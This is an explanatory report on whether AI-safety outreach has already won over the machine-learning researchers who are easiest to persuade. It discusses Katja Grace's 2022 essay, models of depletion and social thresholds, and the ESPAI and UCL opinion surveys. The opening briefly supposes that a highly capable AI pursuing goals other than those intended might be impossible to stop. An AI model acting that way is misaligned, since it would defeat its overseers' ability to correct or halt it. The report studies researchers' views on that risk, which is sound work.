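# Have the AI researchers who are easiest to persuade about safety already been won over?

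## The question and where it came from

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of its members worry above all about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Their worry centres on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. A system far more capable than people that pursued some other goal might be impossible to stop. Machine-learning researchers build these systems, and they disagree among themselves about how seriously to take the danger.

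Since about 2022, people who take the risk of catastrophe from AI seriously have asked how many other researchers they could still persuade, and whether the easiest to persuade have already been won over. In this report, a safety-concerned researcher is a machine-learning researcher who thinks catastrophic harm from advanced AI is a serious possibility. Outreach means deliberate attempts to interest researchers in AI safety, through emails, calls, talks, readings or courses. A convert is a researcher who was not safety-concerned and became so. A reachable researcher is not yet safety-concerned but would probably become so if given arguments or evidence that outreach can supply. The easy converts are the reachable researchers who need the least effort to persuade, and people in the field usually call them the low-hanging fruit.

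The answer affects whether to keep trying to persuade researchers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hundred conversations with researchers once produced ten converts. If the most easily persuaded researchers have already been won over, the next hundred might produce two, and the people holding those conversations would have reason to consider working instead on regulation, public opinion, experiments that catch a real system misbehaving, or training for researchers who already agree. But if nobody has talked to the most easily persuaded researchers yet, giving up on persuasion would mean missing the easiest gains available. No study has directly measured which is the case.

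### The exchange of December 2022

The question took its present form in the discussion of *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by Katja Grace that AI Impacts published on 22 December 2022. People who feared extinction from AI had mostly worked on making advanced AI safe, and Grace thought they had dismissed, without much thought, the option of delaying it. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes slowing AI as far more popular in that community than it was before her essay.

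One common reason for the dismissal was that a slowdown would require convincing a lot of people, and that this is hopeless. On this view the argument for AI risk is too intricate for anyone but an intellectual elite to follow, and even professors on Twitter resist it. Grace replied in the AI Impacts essay that convincing people did not seem that hard. She had talked about AI risk with Uber drivers, her therapist and a makeup artist who had her own rant about it, and could not remember ever having trouble. Her impression was that most people had never heard the arguments. She guessed that many assume somebody programmed modern AI systems line by line, and would worry more if they learned that the makers don't understand how the systems work inside either. She also noted that early writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had persuaded a fair number of people, including her, even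 though, to her knowledge, they had not written a compelling and accessible account that takes less than two hours to read.

Most of this concerns the general public, and a chat with a driver is weak evidence about someone whose career depends on the technology. She had less evidence about researchers. She cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. She also pointed out that many people from AI safety had gone on to work on making AI more capable, some of them running the organisations that do it, and that they presumably already considered AI risky. Finally, she observed that people are often convinced intellectually but don't act on it, and said that in her experience it wasn't hard to help them start.

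She guessed, though she called the guess weak, that the immovable sceptics are mainly in intellectual circles close to the AI-risk community, especially on Twitter. If so, people in AI safety have a distorted picture of how hard persuasion is, because they argue most with the people least likely to change their minds. Researchers further away, who have no public position to defend, might be easier to persuade. That would count against the idea that the easiest researchers have already been won over, because the ones who remain would be people nobody in AI safety happens to know.

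Other people writing about strategy in 2022 assumed nearly the opposite. They thought that researchers and managers in the AI industry knew the subject, must have heard about AI risk long ago, and had not found it convincing. Telling them again would achieve little, so outreach would have to present the risk differently or offer reasons to work on safety that don't depend on fear of extinction, such as interesting problems or a good salary. Some could cite prominent researchers who had spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unpersuaded.

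These positions conflict less than they seem to, because we can learn little from a few famous holdouts about the thousands of researchers who have never spoken publicly. The factual disagreement is about how many researchers have heard a decent version of the case for concern. If nearly all of them have, those who remain unconcerned have in some sense already rejected it, and few of them should be easy to persuade. If most have picked up only a caricature or a headline, the case is still new to them. In 2022 neither side had data on this. Those who said researchers must have heard the case were inferring it from how much people in AI safety had written, but people can write a lot and have few readers.

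Online commenters on Grace's essay pressed her on how much support there really was. One thought that policymakers and the AI experts who answer surveys generally found the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains from moving fast. This person added that most AI companies put almost nothing into addressing the risk, and that their more powerful staff seemed keen to race. The commenter acknowledged that better evidence and arguments could be extremely valuable, but warned that overestimating support leads to bad advice about what to try.

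The remark about low-hanging fruit comes from another comment in the same discussion. The commenter believed that persuasion was not exhausted, and that people in AI safety could do better at reaching researchers who were not yet concerned about safety, but doubted that persuasion could be a whole strategy. The commenter added in brackets, with a question mark, that it was worth considering whether they might be getting close to exhausting the low-hanging fruit. The original claim was therefore very tentative, and the commenter gave no numbers for it and didn't say how anyone could tell whether it was true.

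The comment distinguished two reasons why a researcher might hear the case for AI risk and remain unmoved. The persuader may have explained it badly or chosen an argument that appeals to philosophers but not to engineers. Or this researcher may never have been going to be convinced, whoever did the explaining. The two cases look the same from outside, because either way the researcher listens politely and goes back to work. Failures of the first kind are a reason to improve the outreach and try again, but if most failures are of the second kind, better outreach will achieve little, because fewer researchers can be persuaded than one had hoped.

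The commenter used "convincible" to mean convincible by arguments about AI safety itself. People can also change their minds because they notice that their colleagues have. A researcher whom no argument would have persuaded in 2022 might come to agree once half the department did, without hearing a new argument. So a researcher who is unconvincible in the commenter's sense could still be won over later.

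There was also some soft evidence that past failures were partly the persuaders' fault. The commenter agreed with an existing complaint that people in AI safety talk to unconcerned researchers without the urgency you would expect from someone who thought extinction was near, and suspected that this made them less persuasive. Somebody replied that a simpler explanation was that most of these people did not think extinction was near. The reply seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a more urgent tone would have persuaded more researchers.

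Persuasion and its alternatives can also interfere with each other. Grace's AI Impacts essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who feared that trying to slow AI through regulation would fail and would also make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". If he was right, turning from persuasion to regulation would make some researchers harder or impossible to persuade. Grace replied that many researchers already think the risk is serious, and that none of them wants to destroy the world, so asking for caution means working with them. The disagreement again depends on how many researchers already support the safety community's aims, and on what that support amounts to.

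### Three levels of agreement

"Won over" can mean at least three things, from weakest to strongest. A researcher might agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic when a survey or a colleague raises the matter. They might count the risk among their main worries and would bring it up unprompted. Or they might change what they work on.

Ines, an invented researcher, makes speech recognition run on cheap phones. She fills out a survey with a question about the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. She has never thought about it much and answers 5%, which feels high to her. A month later, a journalist asks what worries her about AI. She talks about faked audio and how few universities can still afford the hardware, then goes back to her work on speech recognition.

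Ines has been won over at the level of assent, and she persuaded herself. Outreach cannot convert her, because she already meets the definition of safety-concerned. Anyone who counts people at this level will include her among those already gained and conclude that the supply of new converts is running down. She has not yet been won over at the other two levels, but she looks like an excellent prospect because she accepts the premise and lacks only a reason to think about it day to day. Grace was describing people like Ines when she wrote of those who are convinced but haven't acted on it. Whether Ines counts as already won over therefore depends on what we want from her.

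People also don't all reach the levels in order. A colleague of Ines might think extinction from AI is a fantasy but still study what happens inside neural networks, which many people count as safety research, because he finds the problem beautiful. He has reached the third level without passing through the first. He is effectively a convert for someone who wants more safety research done, but no use to someone who wants signatures on a call for regulation.

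In 2022, a critic of the more pessimistic strategists argued that it would be hard to convince most researchers that an AI apocalypse is all but inevitable, but that many of them might readily agree that the world needs more work on long-term risks from AI. The critic expected that most of those who agreed would still not change careers, and thought that trying to frighten people into both the belief and the career change at once was likely to achieve neither.

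Researchers can change their work without leaving their jobs, though. Suppose 2% of all AI research time goes to safety. If every researcher moved a further 2% of their time to it, the total would double without anyone resigning. The hours would not all be equally useful, but the third level covers a range of changes, and people who would never consider leaving their jobs may be open to a smaller one.

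The definition of a convert can also vary. The commenter who raised the low-hanging fruit suggested asking how many people would agree that if there is at least a 10% chance that, without strong countermeasures, misaligned AI will cause human extinction within five years, the industry should urgently make large changes to how it develops AI. Someone could agree with this and still do nothing because they put the chance at 1%. That person disagrees only about the probability, and new evidence could change their estimate. Someone who doesn't think a 10% chance would justify those changes is much harder to persuade.

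### Who counts as a machine-learning researcher

The answer also depends on who counts as an AI researcher. The narrowest academic definition covers people who publish at the leading conferences. Grace's organisation surveyed such people in 2016, 2022 and 2023 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, in 2019. Not every attendee publishes there, and the conference has grown since, so "tens of thousands" is about as precise an estimate as is safe for the number of authors across all the leading venues.

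A wider definition includes everyone who posts AI papers on arXiv, the public server where researchers post papers before peer review, and often instead of it. The total depends on how many papers a person needs to qualify, and over how many years. It is likely to include people who helped with one paper and moved on, and it misses those whose employers don't let them publish.

Many of the people it misses work at the companies that build the most capable systems. The only estimate for them is a guess from the debates of 2022 that a few companies and top universities made 80% of the progress, and that fewer than a thousand people were pushing general capabilities forward. The guess wasn't based on a count, and the companies have grown enormously since then, so the true number is probably higher now. Including all the engineers who build products with machine learning would bring the total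 to hundreds of thousands, but few of them do research in any ordinary sense.

Students are the hardest group to estimate. Doctoral students do much of the work behind academic papers, so many of them are already among the arXiv authors. Master's students and undergraduates who haven't published are in none of these counts. There must be at least tens of thousands of them worldwide.

The effort needed to run out of easy converts depends on which group is counted. If the arXiv definition covered a hypothetical 100,000 people, talking to each of them for an hour would take one person 50 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Grace mentions in the AI Impacts essay that she had just written to roughly a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and that perhaps a hundred wrote back. A thousand people is 1% of the hypothetical 100,000, but it would have been enough to include everyone who,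 on the 2022 guess, was pushing general capabilities forward. A determined group of volunteers could talk to that many people in a year. Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she added that she didn't have much evidence for this.

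## Theory: what running out of easy converts would look like

Suppose a team writes to machine-learning researchers every year and persuades a smaller share of them each time. This can happen even if no individual researcher has become harder to persuade. The people most open to the argument may have agreed in the first years and left the pool, so the team is now writing to people who were always less open. Depletion is a fall in the conversion rate (the share of people contacted who become converts) caused by this change in who is left.

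### Depletion in a mixed population

Statisticians know the effect from studies of death, divorce and crime. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss released convicts, who reoffend less often the longer they have been out. The rate can fall this way even if nobody reforms, as long as some convicts are prone to reoffend and others are not. In their illustration, 80% of the population starts in a group with a constant exit rate of 0.06 and the rest in a group with a constant rate of 0.01. The overall rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 because the high-risk people leave faster.

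They also imagine a food market where the price of tomatoes falls all day because customers buy the best ones in the morning. An anthropologist who sees the price fall supposes that the tomatoes are going off, but in fact they keep well.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how this would work for researchers. There are 100,000 of them, none yet safety-concerned. Ten per cent are easy to persuade, and each contact has a 20% chance of converting them. The other 90% are hard to persuade and have a 1% chance. Outreach contacts everybody once a year, converts leave the pool, and nobody's chance ever changes. If π is the easy group's share of those still in the pool, the conversion rate is

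π × 20% + (1 − π) × 1%.

In the first year π is 10%, which gives 2,000 easy converts and 900 hard ones.

| Year | Easy left at start | Hard left at start | Converts | Conversion rate | Easy share of converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 2,900 | 2.9% | 69% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 89,100 | 2,491 | 2.6% | 64% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 88,209 | 2,162 | 2.3% | 59% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 87,327 | 1,897 | 2.1% | 54% |
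| 5 | 4,096 | 86,454 | 1,684 | 1.9% | 49% |
| 10 | 1,342 | 82,217 | 1,091 | 1.3% | 25% |

In year 5, outreach persuades about 1,684 of the 90,550 people not yet persuaded. The conversion rate has fallen by more than a third, though no individual has become harder to persuade.

Someone deciding whether to continue needs to know the marginal yield, meaning what the next unit of effort brings. The five-year average of 2.3% overstates the rate in the fifth year, and overstates the rate in the tenth even more. In the long run the rate approaches the hard group's 1%. The value of continuing therefore increasingly depends on the hard group's rate, which is hard to estimate from early results because most early converts come from the easy group. If the hard group's chance were zero instead, the first year would still produce 2,000 converts and look like a success, but the rate would then fall toward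 zero.

Depletion can also hide improvement in persuaders' skill. Vaupel and Yashin point out that finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort over the preceding century. This was probably because the big, accessible fields tend to be found first, which could outweigh any growth in geologists' skill. To get the rate in year 5 back up to 2.9%, persuaders would have to become about 56% more effective with both groups. A team that had become 30% more effective would still see worse results than in its first year, and might well drop a method that was working.

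Comparing two methods over several years can also mislead. Suppose researchers in one field hear the ordinary pitch, while those in a separate field hear a better one that converts 30% of the easy group per contact but does no better with the hard group. Each field has the example's 100,000 researchers. The better pitch has the higher conversion rate for four years. In year 5 its rate is 1.8%, against 1.9% for the ordinary pitch, because it has used up its easy converts faster. It is still ahead on total converts, by roughly 12,700 to 11,100. Vaupel and Yashin describe such crossovers in death rates, and warn that randomisation doesn't prevent them when the treatment changes who remains.

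### What the result depends on

The least realistic assumption is that outreach contacts everybody every year. Coverage, the share of all machine-learning researchers whom outreach has ever contacted, could be far lower. If outreach contacts a random 2% each year and nothing else changes, it reaches 2,000 people. About 200 of them are easy to persuade, and 40 of those convert. The easy group then shrinks by 0.4% a year and would take over 170 years to halve. By year 5, the conversion rate has fallen only to 2.87%. Nobody could detect that decline, because with about 58 converts a year, chance alone would typically move the count by seven or eight in either direction.

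If outreach has contacted only a small and fairly random part of the field, running out of easy converts cannot explain a steep fall in its conversion rate, and something else must have caused the fall.

Good targeting avoids this. If the same 2,000 contacts a year went only to easy people, outreach would win 400 converts annually and shrink the easy group ten times as fast as random contact does. Its conversion rate would stay at 20% for about two decades, then collapse when the easy people ran out, with no gradual decline beforehand. Real targeting falls between these extremes, because organisers can invite people who have published on neighbouring topics or who come to a talk on safety, but they can't be sure who is easy to persuade.

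Outreach also runs out of easy converts quickly when the population is small. The group advancing general capabilities may be small enough for outreach to win over all the easy converts at a few leading companies while barely reaching the rest of the field.

New researchers also refill the pool. If coverage is full again and 10,000 researchers arrive each year after the first, a tenth of them easy, the conversion rate still falls to 2.0% in year 5, but outreach gains about 2,630 converts that year instead of 1,684 because the pool has grown. Counting converts would therefore show only a mild decline, even though the rate has fallen markedly. The easy group never runs out, because it settles at about 5,000 people, where the number who convert each year equals the thousand easy newcomers. Fields with many students should behave more like this than a fixed list of senior researchers would.

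Finally, people can become easier to persuade. Suppose there are no newcomers, and that in year 5 some event, perhaps a widely reported accident, raises the hard group's chance of being won over from 1% to 3%. Outreach then wins over about 3,400 people that year, more than in its first year, although over half of the easy group has already been won over. The hard group is so large that a small shift in its members' attitudes matters more than most changes in the easy group. A forecast based on the first four years would have been right that the easy converts were running out under the old conditions, but its estimate for year 5 would have been too low by half.

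### When each convert makes the next one easier

In the example so far, people decide alone. But a researcher may hesitate to sign a statement or move into safety work mainly because nobody around them has done so. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard account of such situations. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks in that person's view.

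His main illustration is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, those two bring in the third, and eventually everybody riots. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, and an almost identical crowd would produce one rioter instead of 100.

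If r(t) is the proportion who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold for joining is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when the proportion who have joined equals the proportion willing to join at that level of participation.

The stalled crowd shows why marginal yield can rise. Suppose the rioters are instead 100 researchers, and joining means saying openly that AI could be catastrophic. One speaks up and the rest keep quiet. If outreach persuades any one of the others by argument, two people are speaking. That is enough for those with a threshold of 2 to join, and the rest of the remaining 98 follow in turn. The single conversation has produced 99 converts, at least in public.

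The number of converts can grow slowly for a long time before it jumps. In a hypothetical department of 100 researchers, everyone would take up safety work once ten colleagues had, and outreach wins over one person a year. After nine years of this, a reasonable observer would conclude that the rest can't be persuaded. But after the tenth convert, the other ninety join. Many of them would have had no contact with outreach, so a conversion rate calculated only from people contacted would miss most of the effect.

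We can't tell from average attitudes whether a group is close to such a point. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds spread) is just under 12.2, about six people end up joining, but if it is just over 12.2, nearly all of them do. He had no sociological explanation for this jump, and concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. If he is right, we can infer little from a department's silence about how many of its members privately worry.

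It also matters whom people know. In another of his examples, someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined, which is too few for him to join if he weighs everyone equally. But he knows 20 of these people, 15 of whom have joined, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. He therefore perceives the proportion as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. By the same arithmetic, a convert in a researcher's own laboratory should count for more than a famous convert elsewhere.

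There are good reasons to be cautious about threshold models. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that Granovetter's original work included no empirical tests. They also question the assumption that people always act when their threshold is met and never otherwise. In their simulations, people sometimes join early, hold back or drop out again. A small amount of this randomness made the outcome much more predictable, because one missing person no longer stopped the cascade. It could also start a cascade in a group with too few people willing to go first, and the effects grew with group size. So a cascade among researchers may not need exactly the right person to speak first.

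I expect thresholds to matter most for public statements and changes of work, and least for private agreement. A researcher can safely give a high number in an anonymous survey whatever their colleagues think, but may find it much harder to be the only person in a department working on alignment.

### Spoiling

Outreach can also reduce the number of people left to persuade without converting anyone. Byrnes, the safety researcher Grace quoted as worried about alienating researchers, describes someone telling an AI researcher, in effect, "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse". The researcher tells them to go away. Worse, when someone else later makes a better version of the case, the researcher remembers having already heard it and thought it stupid. Byrnes instead recommends patient teaching, good-faith argument, and research that makes the case more rigorous. He allows for more bluntness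 with people who already accept the danger.

Even a polite explanation can do damage if it is too short. *Idea inoculation inferential distance*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, claims that people who hear a complex idea explained quickly or badly often remember a distorted version, and later dismiss the real argument because they mistake it for the distortion. One reader agreed, and another added that students who get a small version first may lose interest because they think they have "got it". Both readers, like Byrnes, were drawing on experience, and none of the three gave a measurement of how often this happens or how long it lasts.

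Spoiling makes wide coverage look less attractive. Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* models the growth of a social movement by tracking people's awareness of it separately from their inclination towards it. A clumsy mass email could raise awareness and lower inclination. In the example of 100,000 researchers, suppose that every failed contact halves a person's chance of converting next time. The first year still yields 2,900 converts, so the harm doesn't show until the second year, which yields about 1,250 instead of 2,491.

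Demographers face a similar problem when they study famines. A famine kills the frailest people, which should leave a hardier population, but it also weakens the survivors, which can raise death rates for years. Vaupel, Yashin and Manton (1987) found that the two effects depend on each other, because weakening some people more than others creates new differences in frailty that affect who dies later. These effects push later death rates in opposite directions, whereas running out of easy converts and putting off everyone else both lower the conversion rate, which makes them harder to separate.

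Comparing the drop in later converts with the number already converted could show whether earlier outreach put people off or only used up the easy converts. Suppose careful outreach would have won 2,900 of 100,000 people, but a clumsy campaign reaches them first and converts only 100. Depletion removes at most those 100, so careful outreach should still win at least 2,800. If it wins 1,000, and nothing else has changed, the clumsy campaign must have put people off.

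### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Reply rates | Conversion rates | Who converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Fall in groups that outreach has worked heavily; hold up in similar groups it has not approached | Fall towards the hard group's rate, if coverage is high or targeting is good | At first people who need little persuading, later people who need a lot |
| Newcomers refill the pool | Higher among newcomers than among established researchers | Fall more slowly, while the yearly number of converts holds up | A growing share of recent arrivals |
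| An event changes minds | Rise in many places at about the same time | Jump, even among people whom outreach has contacted before | People who earlier heard much the same case and rejected it |
| Thresholds | Stay flat, then rise where colleagues have converted | Stay flat, then rise steeply; many converts had no contact with outreach | Clusters of colleagues, including people no argument had moved |
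| Spoiling | Fall among people who had a bad first contact | Fall among the same people, even if that contact converted almost nobody | Mostly people hearing the case for the first time |

Depletion and spoiling make the most similar predictions. Both predict that replies and conversions will fall where there has been the most outreach and hold up elsewhere, so a decline at the leading companies would fit either. But under spoiling, people who have heard the case once and said no become harder to persuade, while under depletion they are just as persuadable as before.

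A sudden rise in conversions could come from an outside event or from a cascade, in which people who speak up prompt others to do the same. Timing helps a little to tell them apart, since an event should affect distant laboratories at once and a cascade should spread from one group to its neighbours. But an event can also start a cascade by giving a few people a reason to speak first. A flat, low conversion rate is even less informative. It could mean that only people who are hard to persuade remain, that the field is stuck just below the threshold for a cascade, or that outreach has barely reached the field and few people in it were ever easy to persuade.

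Reply rates to emails about safety can hold steady or even rise while the number of new converts falls. People who are already concerned about safety may be the most likely to reply, and their replies are counted unless organisers remove them from the mailing list.

The shape of the adoption curve over time can't settle much by itself either. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2007) showed that contagion, social influence and learning from others' experience each leave a characteristic pattern in how adoption of a new idea speeds up. But Young also cautioned that such patterns are no substitute for good data on individuals. Kandler and Steele studied the spread of modern technologies and found that the typical adoption curve could fit either social learning or differences in people's thresholds. Useful data on AI researchers' views of risk would follow the same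 people over several years and record who contacted them, what they heard, what their colleagues thought at the time, and whether they changed their minds.

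## Opinion surveys: how many researchers are already concerned

The number of researchers that outreach could still convert depends on how many already thought AI could be catastrophic before anyone approached them. Opinion surveys are the best evidence on this, but the two largest seem to contradict each other. In one, about half of researchers gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In the other, only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI.

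### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, each time trying to contact everyone who had recently published at certain leading venues. These were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2016 and 2022, and AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace answers questions about her methods, gives details of the next two. The fourth took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, through the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu. For the first three rounds, the shares of respondents wanting more safety research come from AI Impacts' own write-ups.

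| Round | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% | 72% |

The 2016 figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The later figures come from a question about the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

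The median can double in a year without a large change of opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can sit at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and most of the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%, and it doubles if two more people in every hundred switch to 10%. The survey was near that point in 2024, when 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of three versions of the question gave at least 10%. Sampling error alone is about two and a half percentage points either way.

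The mean moved much less, from 16.2% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3% in 2024. The 2023 and 2024 results also overlap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports in its abstract that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Stated concern probably rose in 2024, but by a few points.

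How many respondents count as safety-concerned depends on how likely they must think catastrophe is to qualify. With a threshold of 10%, about half already qualified in December 2024, so outreach to a similar population could convert at most the other half. With a threshold of 25%, only about a quarter qualified. Many people would consider a 5% chance of extinction serious for any other technology, and at that threshold well over half of the respondents qualified before anybody made the case to them.

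Support for safety research has followed a different trend from the risk estimates. It rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, or more than three points a year, and by three points in the next two years, or about one and a half points a year. The recent rise is small enough to be noise. The slowdown does not by itself show that everyone easily persuaded has been persuaded, or that the remaining 28% are hard to persuade.

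Answers to this question can't support so strong a conclusion, because it asks whether society should prioritise safety research more than it currently does, and the field has grown a great deal since 2016. A researcher who wanted a modest safety field in 2016 would have answered "more" then, and might answer "about the same" now without having changed their mind. For the combined share answering "more" or "much more" to hold steady while the field grows, some people must want more than they used to, or newcomers must want more than the people they replace. Anyone who answered "more" in 2022 and has since become more worried can only move to "much more", which leaves the combined share unchanged.

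Respondents could also favor more safety research without being very worried about extinction or wanting AI development to slow down. If the percentages describe roughly the same people, at least a fifth of the 2024 respondents wanted more safety research but gave extinction less than a 10% chance. Respondents were also split on the pace of AI development. Asked what pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, though the share choosing "much slower" grew from 5% to 9%.

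The surveys also recorded when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out, but the median estimate of extinction risk didn't change. Faster progress doesn't seem to make researchers much more worried by itself, although the median is too coarse to rule out a modest effect.

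### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv since 2020. They wrote to a random sample of 99,516 in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words rather than give probabilities. They then sorted the 3,718 answers to this question into categories by hand.

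Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 126 people, and alignment and control to 4.0%. Three related concerns were counted separately, namely human disempowerment (1.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and worries about advanced AI (2.0%). These five categories together account for at most 12%, and possibly less, because an answer could carry up to three labels and the categories may overlap.

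Of the same researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come mainly from how people use it, and they use the 3% figure to counter the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety.

But researchers can give a risk some probability without it being their greatest worry, so one population could easily produce both sets of results. Most people who drive think they might die in a crash, but few would name it as their greatest worry. Similarly, the 5% given by Ines, the invented speech-recognition researcher, matches the median in AI Impacts' surveys up to 2023, while her worry about faked audio would count towards misinformation in UCL's.

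Researchers can also be optimistic about AI and still see a substantial chance of disaster. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents were optimistic on balance but put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or higher. Many of them would presumably have said yes if UCL had asked them whether the benefits outweigh the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

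Respondents to the two surveys also put the same worries first. In 2024, 83% of ESPAI respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. If UCL had asked these people its question, many of the 46% would have named a different worry.

As a rough calculation, suppose the two surveys had reached people with the same views, so that 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance and no more than 12% named anything related as their greatest worry. Then at least three-quarters of those who gave 10% or more had some other greatest worry. The groups weren't quite alike, since UCL's list included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences, while ESPAI's respondents had published at the field's leading venues. But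 the surveys took place within six months of each other, and the groups would have to differ a lot to explain the gap between 51% and 12%.

This gap matters for outreach because researchers can agree that the risk exists without counting it among their main concerns. Arguing that it exists may give them no reason to treat it as more pressing than misinformation or lost jobs. If "won over" means agreeing that the risk exists, then much of the field has been won over, though not necessarily by outreach, and most of the easy converts are gone. If it means ranking the risk first, hardly anyone has been won over, and the survey doesn't show how many would be easy to persuade.

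UCL's results offer one clue about which researchers remain unpersuaded. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The doubters were far more likely to worry about hype. Explaining to them what a superhuman system might do would be premature, because they don't expect anybody to build one.

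### The dispute over method

Critics have attacked ESPAI's questions as well as its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down an invitation to the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people worried about existential risk. UCL's paper criticises ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and for being run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk. It also objects that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

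Grace had already answered many such complaints in the *FAQ*. Half of the respondents in 2023 got questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up. She accepts that researchers are unreliable forecasters, but thinks their guesses are worth having because people used to claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. She seems to me to be right on this part of the argument, because counting the researchers left to persuade requires knowing only whether someone who says 10% believes it, even if the estimate is wrong.

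Survey answers that change with a question's wording may not reflect settled beliefs. ESPAI includes a general question about the probability that AI advances cause catastrophe, and a version limited to catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The narrower probability can't be higher, because the general question already covers loss of control. Yet in 2022 and 2023 the median was 10% for the narrower version and 5% for the general one. Different people, chosen at random, answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the added wording about control moved the median as much as the change between 2023 and 2024.

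The effect on dates is even larger. In 2016, respondents estimated an even chance that machines would be able to do every task within 45 years, and that all occupations would be fully automated within 122 years. In 2024, respondents' answers to the two questions were still 56 years apart. Portfolio.hu reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

In a study that AI Impacts discusses, Karger and colleagues showed some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who simply gave a percentage. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody else has found this, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those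 who haven't. She adds that it would be odd for someone who means 0.0001% to write 5% when 0% and 1% are available. I think she is right that few people who write 5% mean one in a million, but many of them may not have had a number in mind before they took the survey.

The 2023 survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who care intensely about AI risk therefore can't have produced that result by answering the survey in greater numbers. Researchers who had hardly considered the matter were already giving the answer that people doing safety outreach hope to hear. This could be good news, since the idea seems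 plausible to people when they first meet it, but a view formed in the moment it takes to answer a survey question could disappear just as quickly, so it may be wrong to call these people won over.

### Who answers, and how much it matters

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. It could badly distort both surveys, because at least 85% of the people each contacted (since 2023, in ESPAI's case) did not reply. An extreme case shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard whose median answer to an adapted version of the general ESPAI question, asked before the event, was in the 40–60% range.

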